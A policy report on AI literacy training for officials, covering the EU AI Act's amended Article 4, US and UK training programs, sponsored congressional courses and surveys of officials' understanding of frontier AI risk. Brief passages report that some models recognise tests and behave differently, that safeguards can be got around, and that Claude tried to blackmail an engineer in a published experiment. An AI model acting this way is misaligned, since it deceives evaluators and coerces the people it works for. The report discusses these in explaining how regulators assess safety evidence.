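From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act obliged anyone who develops or uses AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this in July 2026 with a duty to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that under the amended Act organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

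Suppose a housing ministry gives its staff a chatbot. Under the old wording, the ministry had to make a reasonable effort to ensure they knew enough to use it well. Now a decent course is probably sufficient, even if many staff learn little from it. The ministry still has to consider what its staff already know and whom the system will affect, so someone who uses AI to rank applicants for public housing should get more training than someone who uses it to tidy up meeting minutes.

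Public bodies fall under Article 4 because the Act counts a public authority that uses an AI system as a "deployer", just like a company. The main exception is AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which the Act does not cover at all.

The EU said it weakened the duty because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and created extra work, especially for smaller businesses. These are reasonable grounds for sparing a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer customers, but much weaker grounds for sparing a ministry, which has a training budget and makes decisions that people can't avoid by going elsewhere. The EU could have kept the old wording for public authorities and relaxed it for small firms.

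In return, the European Commission and national governments have to help organisations meet the duty. The Commission must publish practical examples, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations with common objectives. Before the change, the Commission's AI Office had collected more than 40 examples of AI literacy programs from companies and the public sector, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*.

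National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law, enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for EU institutions that use AI. The Commission therefore has to support AI literacy among its own staff and answers to the Supervisor for doing so. In January 2024 it also adopted a plan to build its capacity to develop and use AI. Like the training in Washington and London, the plan was mainly about using AI inside the institution.

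Article 4 doesn't oblige anyone to count participants or test them, so a reliable count of participants across the EU is unlikely to exist. It also applies only to people who operate or use AI systems on their organisation's behalf. An inspector who uses a chatbot to write letters should get training for that reason, but Article 4 doesn't entitle her to training in judging whether a company's AI system is safe, even if she spends the rest of her week doing so.

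### How much of it is about frontier AI risk?

The table below compares the programs and the EU duty. A dash means that no figure is readily available.

| Training | Length | Known reach | Test of learning | Risks in the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA series, 2024 | 21 sessions | Over 14,000 registrations | None reported | Privacy, security, purchasing risks |
| OPM modules, 2026 | – | – | – | Responsible use |
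| GSA course on agents, 2026 | 9 hours | – | Quiz before each session | Reliability and safety of agents |
| Partnership for Public Service, 2026 | 18 hours | – | None mentioned | Governance, responsible leadership |
| AI for All, part 1, 2025 | 15 minutes | – | – | Responsible use |
| EU Article 4 | Each organisation decides | – | None required | Risks of AI and possible harm |

None of these descriptions mentions AI helping with weapons or humans losing control of AI. Calculating the exact share of time spent on these risks would require full lesson plans, and an instructor in one of the GSA sessions may well have brought up a dangerous capability. But the share in AI for All's introductory module must be close to zero, because fifteen minutes is barely enough to explain what AI is and give a few examples of its use. The course on agents probably comes closest, since learning why agents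 go beyond their instructions also means learning something about how people could lose control of them.

Leaving frontier AI risk out of training is sensible for most civil servants. A pensions clerk needs to know not to paste people's medical details into a public chatbot, but will never have to decide whether a model could help someone grow a virus. The omission becomes a problem if ministers cite the number of people trained as a sign that the government is ready to regulate frontier AI.

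### What regulators have to know

EU law has a category called "systemic risk" that is close to frontier AI risk. It covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It is somewhat broader than frontier AI risk because it includes fundamental rights.

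The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. The Omnibus gave the office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). So the same law lowered the EU's expectations of what ordinary AI users should know and gave the EU more work that requires experts.

National authorities mostly deal with particular uses of AI, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a much higher standard for these authorities than the one in its Article 4. Each country must give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing. Those staff must also understand data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Governments must review every year whether their authorities meet these requirements.

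Nobody knows all of that well, so an authority needs a team whose members can explain things to one another. An engineer may see that a company tested its hiring software on too few older applicants, but a lawyer has to decide whether the inadequate testing breaks the law. Each must understand enough of the other's subject to know when to ask the other for help.

The Act sets out what these teams should know but doesn't prescribe a course or an exam. Some countries are also behind on appointing the inspectors who would need the training. The Omnibus acknowledges that national governments were late in setting up the bodies and procedures that the Act requires.

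The Act created a scientific panel of experts to add to the AI Office's expertise. Members must have up-to-date knowledge of AI and be independent of the companies that develop it. They can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk and help it develop ways to evaluate models, and national authorities can call on them too. This means the EU doesn't have to teach its own staff everything. But an official still has to notice that a company's evidence looks weak before she can ask a panel member about it, and she has to understand the answer well enough to defend a decision in court.

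Britain has mainly relied on its existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors. The medicines regulator, for instance, handles AI in medical devices. In February 2024 the government promised £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. In May a committee of MPs said this was clearly not enough. The regulators for communications, competition, data protection and finance also pool some of their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum.

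It makes sense for these bodies to share training in the basics of machine learning, which are the same in a bank and a hospital. Each regulator could then teach its own cases. But this approach works poorly for frontier AI risk. If a general-purpose model can guide someone through making a biological weapon, no sector regulator is obviously responsible, so none has a strong reason to train its staff to look for the problem. The government has instead recruited specialists into the UK AI Security Institute to test frontier models.

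### Reading a developer's safety test

Inés, an imaginary lawyer at the AI Office, has completed a good course on chatbots. She can write a clear prompt, checks the answers for invented facts, and never enters confidential information. A developer then sends her a safety report on its new model. The model failed in all 40 attempts to break into a practice computer network, and the developer concludes that it poses no serious cyber risk.

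Inés checks the report as her course taught her to. The network exists, and there were 40 attempts, all of which failed. The report's conclusion may still be wrong even though all its factual statements are correct.

Forty attempts are too few to detect a model that succeeds occasionally. Suppose it succeeds once in every 100 attempts, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails all 40 attempts, and so passes this test, is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. A criminal could let it try 500 times overnight, and the chance of at least one success would be more than 99 percent.

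With 40 failures and no successes, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 7 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row. Inés has to know that the number of attempts matters and whom to ask about it, but she doesn't have to do the calculation.

She also needs to find out how hard the testers tried. A model may do badly because they gave it only ten minutes and no hacking tools, while a real attacker would give it a day and the tools. If the developer left the model's safeguards on, the 40 failures may mean that it refused to help, not that it couldn't. Refusals would reassure her only if people couldn't get around the safeguards.

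The practice network may also not resemble the networks that criminals attack. If it is well defended, the results are weak evidence of what the model could do to a small hospital with old software. The developer may have tested an earlier version of the model and improved it before release, or decided what counted as a dangerous result after seeing the scores. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, so Inés should ask whether the testers looked for signs of this.

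A course on using chatbots covers almost none of these questions, because it teaches people to judge a model's output. Inés has to judge an experiment that a company ran on its own product, so the skills she needs are closer to a drug trial reviewer's than to a good chatbot user's.

Teaching her would take days, but she wouldn't need to become an engineer. An instructor could give her six safety reports, some with serious flaws and some without, and have her write down what she would ask each developer. The sound reports matter because an official who objects to everything isn't much use. Experienced evaluators would do the same exercise, and the instructor could compare her questions with theirs, both to teach her and to see what she had learned.

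### Is mass training a good foundation?

Mass training can't prepare Inés for that report, but it can make specialist training easier. Anyone who has used a chatbot for a while has seen it answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. That experience can help Inés see why a single success or failure proves little, so her instructor can spend less time explaining this and more on safeguards and sample sizes.

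A specialist's colleagues also need to know something about AI. If Inés recommends that the AI Office demand more tests, her director has to decide whether the delay is worth a dispute with a powerful company. He is more likely to decide well if he already knows that developers can't simply read a model's abilities from its code. The press office will have to explain the decision, and the budget office will have to pay for an outside expert.

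Governments also can't predict which officials will need to know about AI. A civil servant who works on fisheries this year may be working on AI regulation next year. Training everyone a little prepares for this without taking much staff time. If as many people took the 15-minute British module as completed the 2024 class, it used about 40,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work by one person. That is little time for an organisation with more than 400,000 employees. The training might also help the Civil Service find future specialists, if it invited participants who did well or asked good questions to take a harder course.

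All of this depends on a harder course being available. In the United States, a lawyer who has finished OPM's modules and wants to know how people test frontier models will find that GSA's course on agents assumes an engineer's knowledge. The 2024 series, which had separate tracks for buyers and policy staff, came closer to filling this gap. GSA partly fills it for its own employees. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes basic training for all GSA staff, followed by courses for different jobs, including legal and purchasing roles. The subjects include model evaluation and how to buy AI.

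GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can run the same standard tests on several AI models and compare the results. It would be excellent for teaching. Legal staff could run a test ten times, then ten more times with different instructions, and see how much the score varies. They would then probably be more suspicious of a safety report that gives a single number.

A weak foundation could also do harm if it makes people feel better prepared than they are. Someone with a certificate in "responsible AI" may be less willing to admit that she doesn't understand a safety report, and her manager may see no need to pay for more training. Course designers could reduce this risk by ending the basic module with a page from a real safety report and a few questions about it. Most participants would get some of them wrong, and would learn that knowing how to use a chatbot doesn't qualify them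 to evaluate one.

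## Who pays and who teaches, and does it matter?

Congressional staffers rarely pay for the AI courses they take. Universities, foundations, companies and campaigners cover the cost, and usually choose the speakers too. Stanford spends about $1,700 on travel, hotel and food for each staffer at its boot camp, and some of the speakers run, advise or invest in technology companies. Such ties are easy to document, but showing that they changed anyone's beliefs or votes is much harder.

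### The rules for free trips

House staff may accept a free trip from a private organisation if it relates to their official duties and the Ethics Committee approves it beforehand. The committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) requires staffers to apply at least 30 days before they leave, and the member or committee leader they work for must certify that the trip is connected to their job. The sponsor must submit a form stating who is paying and why it invited each person, with an hour-by-hour agenda attached, and deliberately lying on the form can be a crime. Within 15 days of returning, the staffer must file the costs, the final agenda and the list of attendees, all of which become public.

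Sponsors that employ registered lobbyists face stricter limits. Their guests may take part in only one day of activities, normally with one night in a hotel. The lobbyists may not travel with the guests or set the agenda, and they may suggest whom to invite only if the sponsor asks for names. Other sponsors can host people for up to 96 hours within the continental United States. The House set time limits because it worried that the public saw such trips as holidays paid for by special interests.

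Universities are exempt from the one-day limit even if they employ lobbyists. In 2025 Stanford's guests were away for about 82 hours, from Monday morning to Thursday afternoon. A chipmaker with its own lobbyists could invite the same people for only one day. But House rules don't restrict speakers as they do sponsors and lobbyists, so the chipmaker's chief executive can talk to them over dinner on a university's trip.

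The House Ethics Committee does not approve trips for professional development, which includes continuing education courses. It does accept educational conferences designed for congressional staff, and the distinction isn't obvious. Stanford stated on the committee's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* and the attached certification from June 2025 that every House invitee had "jurisdictional oversight on artificial intelligence". That description was too broad, since the group included the Democratic leader's director of strategic planning.

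The Senate has a similar procedure. The technology trade show CES used the Senate's *Private Sponsor Travel Certification Form* to invite Senate staff to its event. Briefings in Washington involve no travel, so their organisers don't have to file any of this paperwork.

### What a place at the boot camp costs

The table gives the cost for four House staffers. The 2022 figures come from LegiStorm's *Nawaid N. Ladak trip to Stanford, CA on Aug. 8, 2022* (2022). The 2024 figures come from Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024) and a second form that Stanford completed under House Committee on Ethics rules. The 2025 figures come from Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025).

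| Camp | Flights | Ground transport | Hotel | Meals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,157.95 | $115.00 | $864 | $240 | $2,376.95 |
| 2024, first staffer | $626.50 | $117.90 | $735 | $249 | $1,728.40 |
| 2024, second staffer | $515.99 | $117.90 | $735 | $249 | $1,617.89 |
| 2025 | $719.03 | $85.40 | $576 | $322 | $1,702.43 |

The cost of the 2022 staffer's trip was fairly typical for that year. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists a total of $51,349 for 24 people, or about $2,140 each. The true average may be higher because LegiStorm shows no cost for some of the trips.

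At the 2025 price, bringing 24 staffers to California would cost about $41,000. This leaves out the speakers' time, the classrooms and the salaries of the HAI staff who organise the camp, which may well cost more than the travel.

Capital News Service's *Congressional Travel Explorer* lists 152 Stanford-sponsored trips for 100 congressional offices since 2012, not all of them about AI. Other sponsors have also become interested in AI. In 2024, LegiStorm reported that privately funded travel related to AI had increased significantly since 2022.

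### Who funds the host

Stanford told the House in 2025 that it was the camp's sole sponsor. But Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI* reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, provided most of the money for one camp. It also reports that Russell Wald, then HAI's director of policy, said his division took no corporate funding. The article is a machine-written summary of someone else's reporting, so it is weak evidence for both claims.

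Stanford's statement could be accurate even if the foundation did pay. The two accounts may concern different years, and the House only requires a sponsor to name donors who give money for a particular trip or for congressional travel in general. A company could therefore give HAI money for research without appearing in any travel filing.

Wald's reported promise also covered only his own division, and he now runs the whole institute. Vanessa Parli manages both HAI's research partnerships with industry and its policy engagement, and she moderated the 2026 boot camp's session on business, according to Stanford HAI. HAI's industry and policy work therefore aren't separate, though this doesn't mean that a partner company influenced the agenda.

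HAI also wants Congress to invest in academic AI research. Wald and Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, told about 200 congressional staffers that universities could not afford to do basic research on generative AI, according to TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They’re Fighting To Change That*. Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips such research needs, while Microsoft expected to have 1.8 million. HAI's leaders wrote in their welcome letter to the 2026 boot camp that lasting American leadership in AI "requires sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem".

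They may be right, since independent researchers need computing power to check what companies claim about their models. But a university that teaches staffers about AI and asks their bosses for research money has an interest in the outcome, just as a company does.

### Company speakers

All three panelists at the 2026 keynote dinner had positions at companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, Li runs World Labs, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice sits on the board of C3.ai. Li and Rice had also joined the 2025 discussion, with Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. In 2024, Li held an evening discussion with James Manyika, a senior Google executive who was also on HAI's advisory council.

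Stanford HAI listed 39 speakers for the 2026 camp, not counting moderators and the opening welcome. Four work for technology companies or venture capital firms: Huang, Andy Song of Google DeepMind, and the investors Sarah Guo and Matt Perault. At least five others hold company posts alongside their academic ones: Li, Rice, John Hennessy (who chairs the board of Google's parent company), Philip Wong (who advises the chip manufacturer TSMC) and Amy Zegart (a director of a defense company). These nine make up nearly a quarter of the speakers.

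But company and venture capital staff taught only one of the 15 classroom sessions, plus the dinner with Huang. Academics taught nearly all the rest, and HAI listed the ties above in the speakers' biographies, which participants could read.

HAI has invited some people back, though. Guo, who has backed more than 50 companies, including the AI developer Mistral, appeared in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Perault, who heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spoke in 2025 and 2026. His job includes helping the firm's portfolio companies deal with AI regulation.

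Company employees also speak at events in Washington. On June 12, 2026, the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy held an hour-long briefing for congressional staff on AI and cybersecurity. The Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* shows that one of the four panelists came from Google, one from Comcast and one from Venable, a law firm with a cybersecurity practice. The fourth, Prem Trivedi, directs the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America. Google develops frontier models, so it has a direct interest in what Congress does about AI-assisted cyberattacks.

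Some think tanks take policymakers to the companies instead, for example on the AI Policy Leadership Network's trips to San Francisco. On a visit, an official might talk to engineers who never come to Washington, but the company decides which ones she meets.

### Funders who fear catastrophe

Donors who worry about human extinction also affect which risks officials hear about. ControlAI's briefings are about superintelligence, so anyone who gives it money pays for more meetings on that subject and none on others, such as biased hiring software. lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign and recommended it to people "who take seriously the prospect of human extinction". They reported how many AI companies hire outside lobbying firms in Britain, but did not name the donors who pay ControlAI's staff.

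Nvidia could lose billions of dollars if Congress restricted chip sales, while a donor who wants superintelligence banned usually won't get richer from a ban. But sincere people can be wrong, and a group that warns about a danger can raise money more easily if more people believe the danger is real. Who pays for a campaigner's 45 minutes with an MP therefore deserves the same scrutiny as who paid for Huang's flight. Critics have raised similar concerns about the funding of placement fellowships.

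Commercial interests can also favor strict rules. Navrina Singh, who spoke at Stanford in 2024 and 2025, founded Credo AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI systems. Stricter regulation would probably bring it more customers.

### Three ways to influence an official

A funder or speaker can influence officials without telling them anything false. The organiser can choose topics that suit the funder, staffers can come to trust a speaker, and people who met at a course can find it easier to arrange a meeting later.

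The choice of topics is the best documented of these, because sponsors have to file their agendas. The discussion with Huang was about how to build AI systems "designed and assembled in the United States", a subject in which Nvidia has a great deal at stake. Friar's was about how America could stay ahead of its competitors while keeping innovation open. Neither the 2025 camp nor the 2026 camp had a classroom session mainly about frontier AI risk.

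Much of the agenda matches what Stanford's professors study, so the guests may not be the reason for that omission. Finding out whether a company changed the agenda would require earlier drafts or emails in which a partner asked for a change.

Trust is harder to trace. A staffer who spent an evening listening to Huang alongside a former secretary of state may later give more weight to Huang's views on chip export limits. This could affect legislation, since three of the 15 House staffers on the 2025 list worked for the House science committee. ControlAI also relies on trust in particular people when it shows lawmakers its list of famous names.

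But staffers may also discount what an interested speaker tells them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Nvidia's view of the rules on chip sales was "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy". People who hear from lobbyists every week probably notice such bias too. HAI could measure the effect by asking participants how much they trust each of a dozen people on AI policy, half of them speakers at the camp. It could ask before the camp and again three months later.

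The clearest evidence about later access comes from the campaign group ControlAI, whose supporters have introduced its staff to their colleagues. The evidence for companies is indirect. Their representatives can meet staffers at Stanford's receptions and dinners, but Google has lobbyists who could arrange a meeting anyway. An hour on a panel probably increases access more for a small firm like Credo AI.

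None of this shows that a course changed an official's decision. The closest evidence comes from economics courses for American judges.

### Lobbying and meetings with ministers

Companies spend far more on lobbying than the boot camp costs. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the United States and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent $6 million between them, according to Transformer. Meta's spending alone would pay for about 15,000 staffers to visit Stanford. Not all of the lobbying was about AI, but the four companies' total of $48.5 million is more than Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment cost in its final year, which was $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money.

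The boot camp is therefore unlikely to be the main source of any influence the AI industry has in Congress. Transformer argued that company-sponsored briefings "fill the vacuum" left by the lack of expertise there. This is plausible, although the article did not measure how many briefings staff attend or what they take from them. If it is right, courses also have a reason to limit the time they give to companies, since staffers can already hear from them for free.

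In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted ministers' meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They have ties to ControlAI, so a finding that industry dominates these meetings suits their argument, but they used published government records that anyone can check.

| Meetings about AI | Industry and its supporters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers in all departments | At least 530 | About 1 with ControlAI |
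| Ministers at the technology department | 314 | None with ControlAI |
| Google and DeepMind only, technology department | 37 | 28 with all non-industry groups combined |

They put the ratio of industry to non-industry voices at the technology department at 8.7 to 1. The meeting counts, 314 against 28, give a ratio of about 11 to 1, possibly because they counted meetings with several participants in different ways. On either figure, ministers heard from industry far more often.

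The paper acknowledges that a meeting is not evidence of undue influence. A technology minister has good reasons to see Google about new data centers or software for hospitals as well as about safety rules. ControlAI also concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers. MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet, so nobody can make the same count for Parliament. The government later rejected a ban on superintelligence, but that could be because companies persuaded ministers or because ministers thought it was a bad idea.

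### Should companies teach at all?

Companies know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as how a new model behaved in tests before its release, so a course on frontier AI would probably be worse without anyone who has worked inside a developer. But this is a reason to invite the people who ran those tests, and Stanford has mostly invited others. Friar runs OpenAI's finances. Song worked on mergers, licensing and lawsuits at Apple before he moved into AI strategy and policy at Google DeepMind. Guo is an investor and Perault is a policy specialist. The argument is much stronger for Huang, who knows as much as anyone about the chip industry, and for Manyika, who oversaw research at Google.

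Staffers who attend Stanford's program also hear from critics of the industry. The political theorist Rob Reich and Deborah Raji, who works on AI accountability, both taught in the 2026 session on governance. Reich co-wrote a book subtitled *Where Big Tech Went Wrong and How We Can Reboot*. ControlAI's briefings, by contrast, include no one who opposes its position.

But Reich and Raji spoke on Monday and the companies on Tuesday. A staffer who heard Perault object to a rule had to remember what the critics had said about it the day before, if anything. Putting Raji on the same panel as Perault would let participants practise the critical thinking that Wald wants to teach. The June panel did this better, since Trivedi could answer Google's representative on the spot.

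Public filings make some scrutiny possible. For example, in 2025 Stanford promised a three-hour crisis simulation in its course description, but the hour-by-hour agenda it filed with the House doesn't include one. Participants also have to file the speakers' names, so a journalist can look up the speakers' employers.

However, the checks are not very thorough. Stanford's form for one staffer's trip in August 2024 is dated August 2023, a harmless error that nobody corrected. More seriously, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center complained in its *CLC Letter to House Ethics Committee on Gift Travel Enforcement* that the committee had approved privately sponsored trips that broke the committee's own rules. The letter was about sponsored travel in general, not Stanford in particular.

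Filings also leave out much of what a reader would need to judge the teaching, including a university's general donors, the speakers' investments and what anyone said. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy posted a video and transcript of its June panel, so anyone can check them for misleading claims. Stanford could do the same for its classroom sessions while keeping the staffers' questions private. It could also publish each speaker's financial interests and the name of every company that funds HAI.

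## Did officials' understanding of frontier AI risk change?

By mid-2025, some members of Congress were asking better questions about frontier AI risk, and a 2026 survey found many national security specialists worried about it. It is much less clear whether courses or briefings contributed to this. No published before-and-after test, comparison-group study or follow-up of officials' understanding of the risk is known, although an organiser may have run one without publishing the results.

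### The nearest thing to a direct test

The British government has tested a course with a module on AI, though not on frontier AI risk. The Digital Excellence Programme is an online course, mainly for senior civil servants, with a licence fee of £500 per person. Its AI module takes four hours, according to *LMEP-funded Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Evaluation* (Barnard, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned people to take the course straight away or after the trial was over. ICF, the consultancy that ran the trial, describes it in *Helping the UK Civil Service with impact and evaluation insights* as the first randomised trial of a Civil Service training course.

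At the end, the trained group averaged 51.6 on "AI confidence" and the waiting group 48.2, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial*. But participants were describing their own attitudes, behavior and intentions rather than taking a test of knowledge, so someone who came away overconfident would have scored well. ICF wrote the questions itself because it found no existing measure that suited the course.

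Dropouts weaken the result further. Of the 158 people who signed up, 115 answered the final survey, 47 in the trained group and 68 in the waiting group. ICF had aimed for groups of equal size. If about 79 people started in each, the trained group lost 32 and the waiting group 11. Those who dropped out of the course were probably less keen on it, and losing them would make the training look better than it was. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation of the Digital Excellence Programme for senior leaders* (2025) describes the results as "not definitive".

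*The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians* describes a three-hour workshop that Hopsø and Svanæs eventually want to offer to members of Norway's parliament. Because members are hard to recruit, they piloted it with three young politicians aged 15 to 17.

In one exercise, participants stretched string across a board of pins, each marking the size and price of a house, and used the string to predict the price of another house. The pins represented the training data and the string represented the model. Participants also trained a program to tell squares from circles and triangles. One said afterwards that people on his side of politics often dismiss bias in AI, and that it was important to learn why it can occur.

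His comment is better evidence of learning than praise for the instructor, because he named something specific. But Hopsø and Svanæs report no test given before the workshop, and the exercise on misuse was about leaked health records, not weapons or loss of control. They say they found no earlier research on educational programs for lawmakers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of members of the public, not officials. Researchers questioned the audience at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, before and after the event. They asked how great people thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority they would give to reducing it. An organiser could easily run the same survey before and after a congressional briefing. However, all three questions are about opinions, so a persuasive speaker could change every answer without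 teaching anyone how the risk arises.

Other organisers already have parts of a proper test. Zambia's parliament surveyed all its members and staff before training them and found uneven knowledge of AI, according to IPU, the international organisation of parliaments. The parliament could now ask the same questions again. TMLIRP, a risk pool for Texas local governments, includes a multiple-choice test for employees in its *2025/2026 Artificial Intelligence Training Program*, starting with what AI is. The form records an original score and a corrected one, but no score from before the training, so an employer can't tell what the employee already knew. Digital Government Hub's *Unlocking Digital Excellence* (2025) reports "learning gains" among more than 50 senior managers in British local government, but their course was about digital leadership in general.

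### Being worried and being informed

Discussions of what politicians "get" about AI often run together four different things. A member can have any one of them without the others.

| | Meaning | A member who has only this |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing that some experts think frontier AI could cause severe harm | Has seen the headlines about extinction and thought no more about them |
| Concern | Worrying about such harm | Fears a robot uprising because of a film |
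| Factual understanding | Knowing how developers train and test models, and how harm could come about | Used to be an engineer, but has missed the debate about catastrophe |
| Agreement with a policy | Supporting, for example, licences for frontier developers | Votes for licences because party leaders asked |

The signatures that ControlAI collects mainly measure agreement rather than understanding. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, has separate questions on their familiarity with safety research and their beliefs about the risks. Nobody seems to have surveyed legislators this way.

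### A hearing in June 2025

The best-known example of members asking better questions is a June 2025 hearing on AI held by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall and Thomas Mahnken. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said the members showed an awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago".

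Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research and development. He explained that no programmer writes each rule such a system follows, and that "the system itself effectively writes the rules". This shows factual understanding of a point that surprised many of the British parliamentarians ControlAI briefed. Ro Khanna brought up independent checks on safety standards, which suggests he knew that developers' own assurances might not be enough.

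Other members mainly showed concern. Dusty Johnson said that what the committee had heard had probably scared many of its members. Raja Krishnamoorthi warned of a "rogue AI army" and played a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, although the blogger Zvi says in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that it didn't. Krishnamoorthi also announced a bill that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values", but as Zvi pointed out, nobody yet knows how to ensure this. Krishnamoorthi's speech is poor evidence that he understood the technical problem.

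Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could give rise to an independent superintelligent "actor", but she had no time left for an answer. She introduced the question by citing Beall's testimony, so she or an aide had read it, and the question may have needed no other preparation. Staff often draft members' questions, so a course for staff could improve a hearing even if no member attended one. But Transformer's account doesn't trace any of the questions to a course.

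Neal Dunn's question has a more obvious source. He asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic had published the result itself, and its head of policy, Clark, was sitting in front of him. Clark replied that testing could help find such problems, and Dunn said, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better."

Zvi's view of the hearing was less favorable than Transformer's. He thought most of it was rehearsed talk about beating China, with some excellent questions in between. But he thought it went much better than a Senate hearing the month before, which he called "highly painful". The two hearings had different members, though, so the improvement may only mean that better-informed people were asking the questions.

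That same month, Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer took this as a sign that Congress still didn't grasp the situation, but votes on the moratorium are weak evidence of how well members understand frontier AI risk. Members who understand it may still prefer one national law to 50 state ones, and some opponents may care only about states' rights. A year later, Transformer was still describing a gap in Congress's knowledge of AI.

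### What all the members have said

A hearing shows the views of only a few members on one day. In January 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong tried to cover all of Congress in a post called *What Washington Says About AGI*. The user had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

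Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. Some may know little about AI, others may not have spoken about it in public, and Claude may have missed what some said.

The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously. It describes 14 as worried about safety, though it qualifies some of these descriptions with "somewhat" or "maybe", and the other seven as concerned mainly or only about losing a race with China.

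The quotes also show little about officials' factual understanding. The post illustrates Senator Josh Hawley's concern with his remark that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". That remark doesn't show how much he knows about how a model could escape human control.

The post also claims that "those who know the technology fear it". Its examples are Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer, who is studying machine learning. Three people are too few to support the claim. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, isn't on the list of 21, so either he is a counterexample or the scoring missed him.

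Using AI to produce the scores adds uncertainty. The user checked many of the quotes and some of the scores and found few invented quotes, but called the scores noisy. The user also said AI had written much of the code. GPT-4o may give a higher score to a member who says AI could destroy the world than to one who asks a precise question about safety tests. A commenter who works in politics added that members can express concern about an issue and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

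The count is a snapshot, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed. But the quotes and code are public, and a rerun would cost an estimated $300. Someone could sort the statements by year and have people score them without knowing the dates or speakers. That would at least show whether members now talk about the subject more accurately.

### What the surveys measure

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and over half put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

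This is good evidence of concern, but the second figure depends on how much risk people will accept as well as how much they expect. Someone who would tolerate only a 0.1 percent risk counts as worried whether they think the actual risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries as well as serving officials, and 93 percent had already worked with AI policy. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary staffer thinks. IST also hadn't surveyed them before, so it can't tell whether their views had changed.

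Their answers on biological weapons show why concern is a bad substitute for understanding. At the launch, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70 percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing such weapons, and that another 33 percent thought it would within two to three years. The figures total 103 percent, so either some respondents gave both answers or one figure is slightly off.

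Hopkins was surprised by how much the security officials agreed. She hears more disagreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. Security officials may know things about attackers that biologists don't, or they may underestimate how hard the laboratory work is. A survey of how worried people are can't distinguish between these explanations, but a few factual questions could.

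The consultancy Penta Group surveyed far more people, 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27 percent say AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. This is one of the few surveys that measure change, but it tracks where officials get their information rather than their understanding of frontier AI risk. A staffer who asks a chatbot about that risk may get a good explanation or a wrong answer stated with confidence.

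Penta also found that 69 percent of Republicans use AI daily, compared with 57 percent of Democrats. If daily use taught people about frontier AI risk, Republicans would on average know more about it than Democrats, but Penta would have to test both groups' knowledge to check that.

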